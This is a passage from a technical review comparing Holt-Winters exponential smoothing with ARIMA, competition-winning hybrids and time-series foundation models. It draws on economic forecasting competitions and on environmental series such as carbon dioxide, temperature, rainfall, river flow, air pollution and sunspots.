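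The correlations in the table roughly predict these results. If the errors average zero and have a correlation of r in the forecast period, the correction multiplies the squared error by 1 − 2λr + λ². For Belgian unemployment, λ = 0.42 and r = 0.70 give 0.59, a reduction of 41%. The same formula gives reductions of 23% for government securities, 13% for Canadian employment and 11% for hourly earnings, so the four average 22%. For television licences r was close to zero, so the correction could only add noise.

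Chatfield used the correlations in the yields on government securities to find a better model. The series looked like a random walk, except that a rise tended to follow a rise. His ARIMA model reduced the squared error by 31% compared with standard Holt-Winters and by 8% compared with the corrected version. This model is simple exponential smoothing with α = 1.36, so the forecast overshoots the latest value in the direction of the latest error. Newbold and Granger had not allowed α to exceed 1. The program's starting trend, which the data did not support, had also made the Holt-Winters forecasts worse.

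Chatfield then tried Newbold and Granger's simpler starting values: the first year's average for the level, zero for the trend, and seasonal indices from the first year alone. For Belgian unemployment, these made the squared error 55% larger over the fitting period but 41% smaller over the forecast period. Chatfield leaned towards the simpler values for general use.

This study shows that modest attention can make automatic Holt-Winters much more accurate. It does not show that careful Holt-Winters is as accurate as Box-Jenkins, because Chatfield fitted a new ARIMA model to only one of the seven series and forecast just one month ahead. Chatfield recommended careful Holt-Winters for series dominated by trend and seasonality, and Box-Jenkins where random variation is large. Chatfield refused to forecast a series on new life insurance policies, which had jumped during a sales drive.

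### Applications from 1985 to 2005

The evidence from papers on single applications is broader but less uniform. Gardner lists 66 such papers published since 1985, on subjects from department store sales and exports to hospital admissions and spare parts. Most of the data were seasonal, yet Holt-Winters with a straight-line trend is named in only 14 of the papers. Those 14 include studies of industrial production, tourism, truck sales, mail volumes and a set of macroeconomic variables. The others mostly used simple exponential smoothing or Holt's method.

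Gardner judged that exponential smoothing had forecast poorly in only seven of the 66, and offered an explanation for each. Three of the seven involved Holt-Winters:

| Data | What did better | Gardner's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM product sales | Several Box-Jenkins models | The trend needed damping |
| Calls to telemarketing centres | ARIMA with terms for known events | The data required those terms |
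| Water and gas demand | Models with outside variables | Too many influences for a method that uses only past values |

Holt's method also performed poorly on leading indicators, economic series chosen because they turn before the business cycle does. It was less accurate than models that used related series, as one would expect on data with dramatic turning points.

By this count, Holt-Winters did poorly in 3 of 14 applications and the other versions in 4 of 52. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, and many of the papers did not set out to compare methods. Researchers are also less likely to publish an application that failed, so the list is better evidence of when the method fails than of how often it fails.

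### The M3 and M4 competitions

Forecasting competitions avoid some of these problems by scoring many methods on the same held-back data. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run several, known as the M competitions, on yearly, quarterly and monthly series from business, economics and demography. M4 added weekly, daily and hourly data.

The Theta method won the M3 competition. When all 3,003 series are scored again, the average sMAPE is 12.8% for Theta, 13.1% for automatic ETS and 13.6% for automatic ARIMA. A plain average of the ETS and ARIMA forecasts also scores 12.8%. With automatic selection, ETS beat ARIMA by a small margin, reversing the result of the 1970s, when an expert chose the ARIMA models. None of these methods applies Holt-Winters with a straight-line trend to every series.

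M4 was much larger, with 100,000 series and 61 methods, according to the full report, *The M4 Competition*. The organisers' benchmark averaged the forecasts from simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend, all on seasonally adjusted data. In the first summary of the results, also called *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. All six pure machine learning entries were less accurate than the benchmark, and only one beat a forecast that repeats the last seasonally adjusted value.

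The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, with an average sMAPE almost 10% lower than the benchmark's. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, and a machine learning algorithm chose the weights. Both entries' 95% prediction intervals also had accurate coverage, unlike ordinary ETS intervals on the M3 data.

### How the winning hybrid used Holt-Winters

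Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, built the winning entry. As Smyl (2020) explains in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, it keeps the level and seasonal equations of multiplicative Holt-Winters and drops the trend. For a series with one seasonal cycle, using δ for the seasonal parameter as before, the equations are:

Level: ℓₜ = α yₜ / sₜ₋ₘ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

Seasonal index: sₜ = δ yₜ / ℓₜ + (1 − δ)sₜ₋ₘ

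The program divides recent observations by their seasonal indices and by the latest level, then takes logarithms. This puts a firm with sales of 100 and one with sales of 1 million on the same scale. The neural network receives these numbers and produces one output for each month of the horizon, which the program converts back:

forecast = exp(network output) × ℓₜ × seasonal index

If the level is 200, the December index is 1.3 and the network's output for December is 0.05, the forecast is e^0.05 × 200 × 1.3, or about 273. The network can forecast growth that slows, speeds up or reverses over successive months, whereas Holt-Winters adds the same amount to the level each month.

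Each series has its own smoothing parameters and starting indices, while all the series in a large group share the network's weights. A single fitting procedure adjusts the parameters, indices and weights together to reduce forecast errors. The usual alternative is to remove the seasonal pattern first and then fit the network. Smyl points out that this seasonal adjustment is likely to be worst near the end of a series, where it matters most for the forecast.

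Working in logarithms made the early forecasts too high on average. Smyl therefore used an error measure that penalises forecasts above the actual value slightly more than those below it. For the final forecasts, he averaged over several fitted networks and several late stages of fitting. For hourly data, the program used a second set of seasonal indices, as in Taylor's method for electricity demand.

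The result is good evidence that the level and seasonal equations are useful inside a larger model, but it doesn't support the straight-line trend, which Smyl replaced. The entry also combined several improvements, including shared learning across series and heavy averaging, so it is impossible to tell from its score how much each contributed.

### A simulated Holt-Winters series

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series, so they knew the process behind each one, which is never the case with real data. For each of nine processes, they generated 200 series at each of four fitting lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). They forecast the next 12 periods with automatic ETS, automatic ARIMA, Theta, the average of these three, the seasonal naive forecast and TimesFM-3, a forecasting foundation model that Google released in August 2026. They fixed the design before producing any forecasts.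 TimesFM-3 could not have seen the series in training, although its training data included other simulated series.

One of the nine processes was the model behind additive Holt-Winters, with α = 0.3, αβ = 0.01 and γ = 0.2. It started from a level of 100, a trend of 0.2 a month and a seasonal swing of 10 either way, with random errors of standard deviation 2. The average MASE was:

| Months of history | Automatic ETS | Automatic ARIMA | TimesFM-3 | Seasonal naive |
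|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 48 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 96 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.04 |

On 200 series generated by an ETS model, automatic ETS given two years of data had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast. Because of the AICc penalty, it chose simple exponential smoothing for every series, so its forecasts stayed flat while the data swung by 20 units.

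With four years of data, the selection method always chose a seasonal model, but it chose the true model for only 40 of the 200 series. It most often chose a model with a multiplicative seasonal pattern and no trend. Holt-Winters includes a trend, so even this test does not evaluate Holt-Winters.

ARIMA's small lead in the longer series means little, because the choice of software mattered as much as the choice of method. When Ebrahim and colleagues refitted the same series with the R functions, ETS had a MASE of 0.72 with 96 months of data, and ARIMA had 0.75.

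### A changing seasonal pattern

Another process is directly relevant to whether to revise the seasonal indices or hold them fixed, because it had no trend and its seasonal pattern changed cumulatively from year to year. With 200 months of history, Theta, which removes one fixed seasonal pattern estimated from the whole history, had a MASE of 4.16. The MASE was 1.09 for automatic ETS, which can revise the indices, 1.05 for the seasonal naive forecast and 0.89 for ARIMA.

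Theta became less accurate as the history grew from 48 to 200 months, because its fixed seasonal indices averaged in more outdated years. The M4 benchmark of simple, Holt and damped smoothing lost accuracy for the same reason. This is the clearest evidence in the study for the seasonal equation of Holt-Winters, although the process is an extreme case and many economic series have much steadier seasonal patterns.

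Revising the seasonal indices helps only if the program estimates the seasonal parameter well. With 96 months of the same process, ETS had a MASE of 2.41 in the Python package StatsForecast and 1.04 in R. The Python search had stopped at a seasonal parameter near zero, although a much higher value fitted far better. If the estimated parameter is almost zero but the series' seasonal pattern has visibly changed, the analyst should rerun the search from a different starting point.

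### Breaks and saturation

Two non-seasonal processes imitated common economic difficulties. In one, the level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. In the other, growth followed an S-shaped curve and was slowing down when the forecasts began. The average MASE for selected lengths was:

| Process and length of history | Last value repeated | Theta | Automatic ETS | Automatic ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
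|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, 24 periods | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Jump, 96 periods | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Saturation, 24 periods | 5.42 | 3.18 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Saturation, 48 periods | 4.24 | 2.26 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| Saturation, 96 periods | 1.66 | 0.82 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Saturation, 200 periods | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Most of the methods adjusted to the jump, since even the shortest series included seven observations at the new level. But the jump inflated the classical methods' estimates of the error variance, so their 80% prediction intervals covered at least 96.6% of outcomes and were about twice as wide as those of TimesFM-3.

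On the saturating series, automatic ETS did fairly well with 24 periods of history, when growth was still close to its fastest. With 48 periods, growth slowed sharply during the forecast period, and ETS's error was more than twice that of TimesFM-3.

The ranking changed when Ebrahim and colleagues generated the processes again and forecast 48 periods ahead. On saturating series that had already levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a decline to 128 on average. Its MASE was 8.37, against 2.35 for automatic ETS and 1.11 for repeating the last value. Two other foundation models also forecast a decline, and the researchers could not establish why.

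Over the original 12 periods, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and automatic ETS in two. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the lowest, while ETS's was up to 3.5 times the lowest. The largest ratio for ETS came from series with only two seasonal cycles. Without those series, its maximum was still 2.7, and TimesFM-3's was still 1.31. For a firm that cannot inspect its series, avoiding such large errors may matter more than a slightly lower average error.

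### The same methods on M4 and macroeconomic data

Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast the official 18-month test period for 1,000 monthly M4 series. They repeated the forecasts after cutting each history to its last 24 months:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE, full history | MASE, last 24 months only |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 runner-up | 7.82% | 0.889 | |
| Smyl's hybrid | 7.98% | 0.907 | |
| TimesFM-3 | 8.05% | 0.929 | 1.046 |
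| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 8.16% | 0.929 | 1.096 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 8.50% | 0.939 | 1.175 |
| Automatic ETS | 8.45% | 0.966 | 1.129 |
| Average of simple, Holt and damped | 8.50% | 0.982 | |
| Theta | 8.59% | 1.006 | 1.150 |
| Seasonal naive | 10.39% | 1.306 | 1.306 |

Automatic ETS's error was 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and 4% higher than TimesFM-3's. In a wider test with up to three starting dates per series, TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than ETS on average, but it had the lower error on only 54% of the series. Averaging ETS's forecasts with those of two other classical methods removed the difference.

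Cutting the histories to two years reduced accuracy much less here than in the simulation. ETS still beat the seasonal naive forecast, probably because many real series have weak seasonal patterns, so leaving them out adds little error. The sample was limited to series with at least 120 observations before the cut, and the foundation models' training data could have included the M4 series.

Newer data reduce that risk. Ebrahim and colleagues took 101 monthly series from FRED-MD, a database of US macroeconomic indicators, and forecast January 2025 to June 2026 using the previous 20 years of data. The mean MASE was 0.540 for automatic ARIMA, 0.556 for the average of the three classical methods, 0.572 for automatic ETS, 0.607 for TimesFM-3 and 0.896 for the seasonal naive forecast. Only the difference between TimesFM-3 and the seasonal naive forecast was statistically significant.

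The medians were closer, at 0.455 for ETS and 0.426 for TimesFM-3. A few large misses raised the mean for TimesFM-3, which forecast that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue much further than they did. ETS's 80% intervals covered 91% of the values, so they were too wide over these 18 months.

These results come from one starting date, and economic series tend to move together, so 101 series carry much less information than 101 independent ones. The data came from the August 2026 edition of the database, so the histories included revisions that no forecaster had in December 2024.

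### Macroeconomic tests that leave out exponential smoothing

Carriero and colleagues designed their test to avoid that problem. They trained their foundation model, MACROCAST, which has only one million parameters, on simulated series. They then adjusted it with further series simulated from economic models fitted to the figures available at each date. In a real-time test on FRED-MD, it beat an AR(1) model, which forecasts from the latest value alone, for about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon.

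MACROCAST also did better than two standard economic models that use many series at once, a Bayesian vector autoregression and a dynamic factor model. It matched or surpassed Chronos-2, a 120-million-parameter foundation model from Amazon. None of these benchmarks is an exponential smoothing method. An AR(1) model can be easy to beat on a series with a strong trend, so beating it doesn't show that MACROCAST would beat Holt's method or a damped trend method.

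Jetwiriyanon and colleagues tested three foundation models on growth in New Zealand's GDP and three of its sectors from 1999 to 2024. They compared them with a forecast that repeats the last growth rate, ARIMA, and two models from the country's central bank. The foundation models matched or beat these alternatives overall. They became less accurate during rapid shocks but recovered faster than the classical models. This study, too, left out exponential smoothing, so it does not show how quickly a Holt or Holt-Winters forecast would have recovered from the pandemic.

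Using growth rates instead of levels matters in such a test. Suppose output falls by 10% for one quarter and then returns to its old level. Year-on-year growth is −10% in that quarter and +11% four quarters later, even though output has already been back at its old level for three quarters. Forecasting the level avoids this distortion. However, if the shock has entered the seasonal index, a Holt-Winters forecast carries it into the same quarter of the next year.

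Carriero and colleagues describe a further test from 2026, by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues, in which Chronos-2 beat Bayesian vector autoregressions on average, with the largest margin during crises. This result is hard to interpret because Chronos-2, released in 2025, may have been trained on data from the financial crisis and the pandemic. Holt-Winters can't benefit in this way because it uses only earlier values of the series it forecasts.

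Exponential smoothing is fast enough to include in these tests. Ebrahim and colleagues timed automatic ETS at about a tenth of a second per series on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took about half as long but used 12 threads, and its licence does not allow commercial use.

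## Accuracy on environmental series

Holt-Winters can forecast the part of an environmental series that comes from its trend and seasonal pattern, but not the part that depends on next month's weather. Trend and season account for nearly all the variation in carbon dioxide data but very little in Australian rainfall. In most environmental series, the unpredictable part limits the accuracy of any method that uses only past values, so sensible methods often have about the same error.

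### Carbon dioxide

Monthly carbon dioxide concentration should suit additive Holt-Winters about as well as any real series could, because its seasonal swing changes slowly, its noise is small and its trend has lasted for decades. But few published studies test Holt-Winters on it. Bharadwaj, Gupta and Arjunan (2026), in *Air Quality Arena*, cite a 2025 study by Saurav and colleagues that applied foundation models to carbon dioxide, with and without further training.

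A rough calculation shows what a straight-line trend would have achieved. The annual average at Mauna Loa in Hawaii was 338.8 parts per million in 1980, 354.5 in 1990, 369.7 in 2000, 390.1 in 2010 and 414.2 in 2020. Suppose a forecaster extended the average growth of the previous decade for another ten years. The errors at the end of the ten years would have been:

| Forecast made in | Straight line | Damped trend, φ = 0.98 per month | Last value repeated |
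|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.5 too high | 9.4 too low | 15.2 too low |
| 2000 | 5.2 too low | 14.7 too low | 20.4 too low |
| 2010 | 3.7 too low | 16.5 too low | 24.1 too low |

Even with a φ of 0.98, a damped trend adds only about 45 months' worth of growth over 120 months. The damped trend did well on large collections of economic series, but it would have been a poor choice here. The straight line was too low after 2000 and 2010 because growth sped up. Holt-Winters would have used its latest slope estimate instead of a ten-year average, so its errors would have been somewhat different.

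The seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat on this series because it always omits a year's growth. Growth is about 2 parts per million a year, so an error of 0.4 parts per million gives a MASE of only 0.2. Last year's value plus the previous year's growth is a tougher benchmark.

The calculation also assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. If cuts in emissions halved growth from 2.4 to 1.2 parts per million a year, a straight-line forecast would be 12 parts per million too high after ten years. Holt-Winters has no input for emissions, so it gives the same forecast for every climate policy. That forecast may be useful for the next few years, but a government comparing policies needs a model that links emissions to concentrations.

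### Global temperature

Fildes and Kourentzes, in *Validation in models of climate change and forecasting accuracy* (2010; later version 2011), asked whether simple forecasting methods could compete with a climate model over a decade or two. They used annual global temperatures from 1850 onwards, which have no seasonal pattern, so the relevant methods were simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend. The comparison also included autoregressive models and neural networks. The climate forecasts came from a system at Britain's Hadley Centre that starts from observed atmospheric and ocean conditions and produces forecasts up to ten years ahead.

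*Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, a critique of climate-model forecasting, reports that all six extrapolation methods were more accurate than climate models' "business as usual" projections for the 20 years to 2007. This is weak evidence for straight-line trends in general because it covers one series over one period, when temperatures were mostly rising. Global temperature rose quickly from about 1920 to 1940 and then stayed fairly level until about 1970, so a trend line drawn in 1940 would have been much too high by 1960.

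For forecasts a decade ahead, Fildes and Kourentzes recommended combining standard time series methods with the structure of a climate model, not replacing climate models with extrapolation. In a published comment, Keenlyside (2011) welcomed their use of forecasting methods and noted that researchers had judged climate models by how well they reproduced the climate rather than how well they predicted it.

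Accurate ten-year forecasts would still be little guide to temperatures in 2100 under much higher or lower emissions. The record used to fit any smoothing method does not include those conditions, whereas a climate model can at least represent the physical effect of the change in emissions.

### Monthly temperature at weather stations

Monthly temperatures at a single station have a strong seasonal pattern and a trend that is tiny compared with the weather. Papacharalampous, Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis (2018), in *Predictability of monthly temperature and precipitation using automatic time series forecasting methods*, tested 985 temperature series and 1,552 precipitation series from around the world. They fitted each method to the years 1950 to 1985 and forecast the next 48 months. The table gives the median root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) across stations:

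| Method | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's monthly values repeated | 2.29 °C | 53.7 mm |
| Random walk with drift, seasonally adjusted data | 2.60 °C | 53.7 mm |
| Simple exponential smoothing, seasonally adjusted data | 1.68 °C | 41.9 mm |
| Theta, seasonally adjusted data | 1.68 °C | 42.1 mm |
| ARFIMA, seasonally adjusted data | 1.63 °C | 41.8 mm |
| BATS, seasonally adjusted data | 1.62 °C | 41.9 mm |
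| BATS with its own seasonal pattern | 1.84 °C | 42.4 mm |

ARFIMA extends ARIMA to series whose correlations fade very slowly. BATS is like TBATS but keeps a separate seasonal index for each period instead of using sine and cosine waves. None of these methods is Holt-Winters, though BATS with a seasonal component is closely related to it.

Simple exponential smoothing reduced the temperature error by 27% compared with repeating last year's values. Much of that gain comes from averaging. If temperatures vary independently around a fixed monthly pattern with standard deviation σ, repeating last year's value gives errors with a standard deviation of 1.41σ, while forecasting with a 36-year average reduces this to 1.01σ. In the test, repeating last year's values gave an error 1.41 times that of the best method.

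The study did not use the long-run average for each month as a benchmark, which would have been harder to beat. The median errors of the better methods were close to the median standard deviation of the seasonally adjusted series, so a long-run monthly average would probably have been almost as accurate at many of these stations.

When BATS modeled the seasonal pattern itself, its median temperature error was also 14% larger than when it used a fixed pattern estimated from the whole history. The simulated series described earlier, whose seasonal pattern changed cumulatively, gave the opposite result. The timing of summer and winter is far more stable than that of the shopping season, so frequently revising the seasonal indices mostly adds noise. A Holt-Winters model fitted to such data should therefore have a small γ, and a large one is suspect.

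### A direct test on 13,104 series

In *Massive feature extraction for explaining and foretelling hydroclimatic time series forecastability*, Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues (2021) tested additive Holt-Winters, among other methods, on 2,432 temperature, 5,071 precipitation and 5,601 river-flow series, each 40 years long. They fitted the methods to the first 30 years, forecast the next 12 months, added that year's observations to the data and repeated this until they had ten years of forecasts.

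The test compared three additive exponential smoothing models: one with no trend, one with a straight-line trend (Holt-Winters) and one with a damped trend. It also included an automatic choice among the three, seasonal ARIMA, BATS, TBATS, complex exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast. The exponential smoothing, BATS and TBATS forecasts were about equally accurate, and the seasonal naive forecast was mostly the least accurate.

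The trend could hardly have changed temperature much over 12 months. A station that warms by 0.3 °C per decade warms by 0.03 °C in a year, compared with a typical forecast error of more than 1.5 °C in the 2018 test. At this horizon, a straight-line trend brings little benefit, and it does little harm if β is small. Over several decades the trend matters more, and so does any error in its slope.

Papacharalampous and colleagues scored the forecasts by the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, a common measure in hydrology:

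efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the actual values from their average)

A perfect forecast has an efficiency of 1, and one that is only as accurate as a flat line at the average of the test period has an efficiency of 0. High scores are easy to achieve on temperature because even a crude forecast can reproduce the difference between January and July. In the 2018 test, repeating last year's values had a median efficiency of 0.91 and simple exponential smoothing had 0.95. That difference corresponds to a reduction of more than 40% in squared error.

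Efficiency can also mislead in comparisons between regions. Simple exponential smoothing had a median error of 1.02 °C in Oceania and 2.66 °C in Siberia, yet its efficiency was lower in Oceania (0.93 against 0.96) because Siberia's errors were small relative to its large seasonal swing. For the same reason, the low efficiency of temperature forecasts in equatorial climates in the 2021 study does not necessarily mean large errors in degrees.

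Across all three kinds of data, stations with stronger seasonal patterns had higher efficiencies. This held even when the researchers measured seasonal strength on the first 30 years and forecast accuracy on the last ten, so an analyst can roughly judge the likely accuracy before forecasting. However, the researchers used the efficiency of the best method at each station, which they identified from the test results. A forecaster who has to choose a method in advance will usually do a little worse.

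### Rainfall and river flow

Precipitation has much more noise relative to its seasonal pattern. In the 2018 test, repeating last year's values had a median efficiency of −0.38, worse than always forecasting the average. Simple exponential smoothing had a median of 0.14. Its regional medians were 0.70 in Africa between the equator and 20° north, 0.49 in East Asia, 0.12 in northern Europe, 0.09 in North America and 0.04 in Australia. Forecasts are useful where a wet season arrives at the same time every year, but in Australia they explained almost none of the variation.

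Papacharalampous and colleagues removed the seasonal pattern by either additive or multiplicative adjustment, and the choice affected when the errors occurred. In the African region, additive adjustment gave larger errors than multiplicative from October to April and smaller ones during the rest of the year. The overall error of simple exponential smoothing hardly changed, at 45.8 mm with additive adjustment and 45.2 mm with multiplicative. Because some months had no rain, the researchers had to add 10 mm to every observation before the multiplicative adjustment.

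River flow can be easier to forecast than rainfall because a catchment stores water. In the 2021 study, snow climates had the highest efficiencies because snow accumulates and melts at similar times each year. Rivers that respond quickly to rain are harder to forecast. The researchers inspected the flow series and excluded those with irregularities that human activity might have caused, such as abrupt changes in the average, so forecasts for a river with a new dam or a large irrigation scheme would be worse than these results suggest.

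How much a flood changes later forecasts depends heavily on the smoothing parameters. Suppose a river normally carries 200 cubic metres per second in March, but a flood raises this year's average to 600. With the heating oil dealer's parameters (α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2), the error of 400 adds 344 to the forecast for the following March, before later observations correct it. With α and γ at 0.05 and β at 0, it adds 40.

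Small smoothing parameters keep a March flood from distorting the next year's river flow forecast, but they also miss the flood's short-term effect. Wet ground and full reservoirs may keep April's flow above normal, though the flood should have little effect by the next March. Holt-Winters can't represent this return to normal because it carries any increase in the level forward indefinitely. Taylor's adjustment for electricity demand adds a share of the latest error to each forecast, and the share shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. This suits rivers better than raising α.

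Papacharalampous and Tyralis (2020), in *Hydrological time series forecasting using simple combinations*, tested simple exponential smoothing and other methods one year ahead on 90-year records of annual river flow from about 600 stations in North America and Europe. These data are useful for comparing estimates of the level, but annual totals have no seasonal cycle, so they can't show whether Holt-Winters handles the spring melt well.

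### Air pollution: the Air Quality Arena

Air pollution follows daily and yearly patterns, but wind, rain and local emissions can change it within hours. The Air Quality Arena covers 14,139 hourly series, each recording one pollutant at one station from July 2022 to June 2025. The stations are in the United States, India, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Mexico. The six pollutants are two sizes of particulate matter (PM2.5 and PM10), nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and ozone.

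Bharadwaj and colleagues kept only series with at least 70% valid observations and no gap longer than two weeks, and filled the remaining gaps with estimates. For China, they tested a sample of 200 stations per pollutant. Each method forecast the next 24 hours from the previous 168, and the window then moved forward a day. The researchers trained the four machine learning baselines on the first year of data and used the other two years for testing. The 11 foundation models were not trained on these data. In the training data they could inspect for these models, the researchers found no overlap in time with the test data.

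The overall scores, relative to a seasonal naive forecast, were:

| Method | Type | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTS++ | Foundation model | 0.779 | 0.454 |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 0.783 | 0.455 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 0.783 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST | Trained neural network | 0.830 | 0.463 |
| Automatic ETS | Fitted to each 168-hour window | 0.895 | 0.788 |
| DLinear | Trained linear model | 0.900 | 0.565 |
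| DeepAR | Trained neural network | 0.909 | 0.491 |
| LightGBM | Trained decision trees | 0.927 | 0.577 |
| Kairos | Foundation model | 1.012 | 0.643 |
| Seasonal naive | Benchmark | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers fixed the errors and seasonal pattern of ETS as additive and let the software choose the trend, so ETS was additive Holt-Winters only in the windows where the software chose a straight-line trend. The benchmark for MASE repeats the value from 24 hours earlier. A daily cycle is also the only realistic one for ETS, because 168 hours of history contain seven daily cycles but only one weekly cycle. ETS therefore could not model the weekend drop in traffic pollution, although a method with two seasonal cycles might have done so with a longer history.

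On MASE, ETS was 11% better than the seasonal naive forecast and 15% worse than the best foundation model. It also beat three of the four trained baselines, which looks impressive for a method that had seen only a week of data. The detailed results show that this ranking depends heavily on how MASE scales the errors. For nitrogen dioxide in India, the scores before division by the benchmark's were:

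| Method | MASE | Mean absolute error, micrograms per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|
| VisionTS++ | 1.08 | 4.85 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.22 | 5.77 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.34 | 6.30 |
| PatchTST | 1.55 | 5.21 |
| LightGBM | 1.62 | 5.27 |
| DLinear | 1.80 | 5.26 |
| DeepAR | 2.77 | 5.51 |

All four trained baselines had smaller errors than ETS in actual concentrations but larger scaled errors. Their mean absolute errors were lower than those of ETS for all six pollutants in India. The scaled error, MASE, is divided by the average day-to-day change in the preceding 168 hours. If a sensor's readings barely change all week, the divisor is close to zero and even a small error produces a very large MASE. ETS forecasts that the flat readings will continue, whereas a trained model may forecast the usual daily rise and fall.

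A similar reversal occurred with sulphur dioxide in Germany, where LightGBM had a higher MASE than ETS (4.39 against 1.33) but a 26% lower mean absolute error. The researchers had already removed the most extreme cases, including 53 sulphur dioxide stations in the United States. In Britain, where flat weeks seem to have caused fewer problems, ETS had a higher MASE than all four trained baselines for every pollutant except carbon monoxide. ETS's overall lead over three of those baselines is therefore poor evidence that it forecasts pollution better.

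ETS's overall CRPS was 80% higher than that of TimesFM-2.5, but the gap varied widely by pollutant. In Britain, it was 17% to 25% for five pollutants and 123% for sulphur dioxide, whose concentrations are often close to zero. The split was almost the same in Germany. ETS with additive normal errors gives a symmetric range around the forecast. This range can extend below zero and is a poor fit for a series of low readings with occasional spikes.

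The foundation models' advantage over ETS is more convincing because it appears in both scaled and unscaled errors. VisionTS++ had a lower mean absolute error than ETS for every pollutant in Britain, China, India and Germany. But the test covered only 24-hour forecasts from one week of history, and no method received weather forecasts. It does not show how Holt-Winters would compare on monthly pollution averages with ten years of data.

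### What outside variables add

Many environmental series depend on outside variables that a forecaster can measure or predict separately. In a 1997 study of water and gas demand by Fildes and colleagues, Holt-Winters was less accurate than models that included such variables, and Gardner lists this result among the method's failures. A cold spell raises gas demand straight away, but Holt-Winters can react only after the extra demand appears in the data.

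The benefit depends on how well the forecaster can predict the outside variable. Suppose gas demand rises by 3 units for each degree of cold, temperatures vary around their seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and other influences have a standard deviation of 5 units. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the demand forecast is:

| Information about temperature | Calculation | Forecast error |
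|---|---|---|
| Seasonal normal only | √(5² + 3² × 4²) | 13.0 |
| Forecast with a typical error of 2 °C | √(5² + 3² × 2²) | 7.8 |
| Actual future temperature | √5² | 5.0 |

Error would fall by 62% in a test that uses the actual temperature, but by 40% for a real forecaster, who has to rely on a weather forecast. The advantage disappears at horizons where the weather forecast is no better than the seasonal normal.

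A recent study of Beijing shows how large the difference can be. Gondal, Ul Qudous and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality*, forecast hourly PM2.5 a week ahead from 23 starting dates. Their methods included a seasonal ARIMA model but not Holt-Winters. The mean absolute errors, in micrograms per cubic metre, were:

| Method and information | Error |
|---|---|
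| Last value repeated | 125.7 |
| Last day repeated | 121.5 |
| ARIMA, past PM2.5 only | 115.2 |
| ARIMA, plus actual future concentrations of four gases | 30.5 |
| Prophet, plus nine actual future variables, including PM10 | 15.9 |

Prophet is a curve-fitting method from Facebook. Using past values alone, ARIMA was only 5% better than repeating the last day's value. Adding the four gases cut its error by 74%, but future gas concentrations are not known when a forecast is made. PM10 had the strongest link to PM2.5, but it includes PM2.5, so knowing its future value is close to knowing the value being forecast. The researchers say they did not test forecasts made with predicted gas levels.

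In the same study, exponential smoothing had a small success in correcting other models' forecasts. Each week, the researchers averaged the forecast errors, smoothed these averages with α = 0.3 and added the result to the next week's forecasts. This reduced the error of a Prophet model fitted only once from 43.9 to 37.7. Refitting Prophet every week gave 38.7. For ARIMA, the error fell only from 30.5 to 29.9, which could easily be chance. An organisation with a good model based on outside variables can therefore use simple exponential smoothing to correct that model's persistent errors rather than to forecast the pollution itself.

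### Sunspots and a cycle that changes length

Sunspot numbers rise and fall over about 11 years, but individual cycles have lasted roughly 9 to 14 years. With monthly data and an 11-year period, Holt-Winters needs 132 seasonal indices and revises each one only once every 11 years. By the rule derived earlier, a smooth wave forecast is better than a flat line only if its timing is off by less than one-sixth of a cycle, or 22 months here.

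Dang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested multiplicative Holt-Winters on monthly sunspot numbers in *A comparative study of non-deep learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning methods*. Their data began in 1749, and the test period ran from April 1999 to January 2022. The root mean squared error was 61.4 for Holt-Winters, 54.1 for seasonal ARIMA, 60.2 for Prophet and 48.4 for NASA's published forecast. The best single neural network had an error of 29.9, and a combination of four networks had an error of 25.7.

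The sunspot forecasts from Holt-Winters, ARIMA and Prophet all rose and fell about every 11 years, but their peaks and troughs were far from the actual ones. The peaks vary in both size and timing, so the strength of the next cycle can't be predicted from additive or multiplicative indices of past cycles. Specialists have also had trouble predicting it, and the forecasts that Dang and colleagues collected for the peak of the following cycle ranged from 57 to 229.

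The test period covers only about two solar cycles, however, so the neural networks' lead is based on very few peaks. The study also lacks a simple benchmark, such as the long-run average or the previous cycle's values, so readers can't tell whether Holt-Winters, which did worse than the alternatives, had any skill.

### Weaknesses of single-site comparisons

A study of one river or monitoring station can help the people who manage it, but its ranking of methods may not apply elsewhere. Chance alone makes a short test unreliable. If monthly forecast errors are independent and normal, the average of 12 absolute errors has a standard error of about 22% of its value. Ten years of monthly forecasts reduce this to about 7%. When two methods are tested on the same months, much of the same chance variation affects both, so the difference between them is less uncertain. Even so, a lead of a few per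 cent over one year is weak evidence that one method is better.

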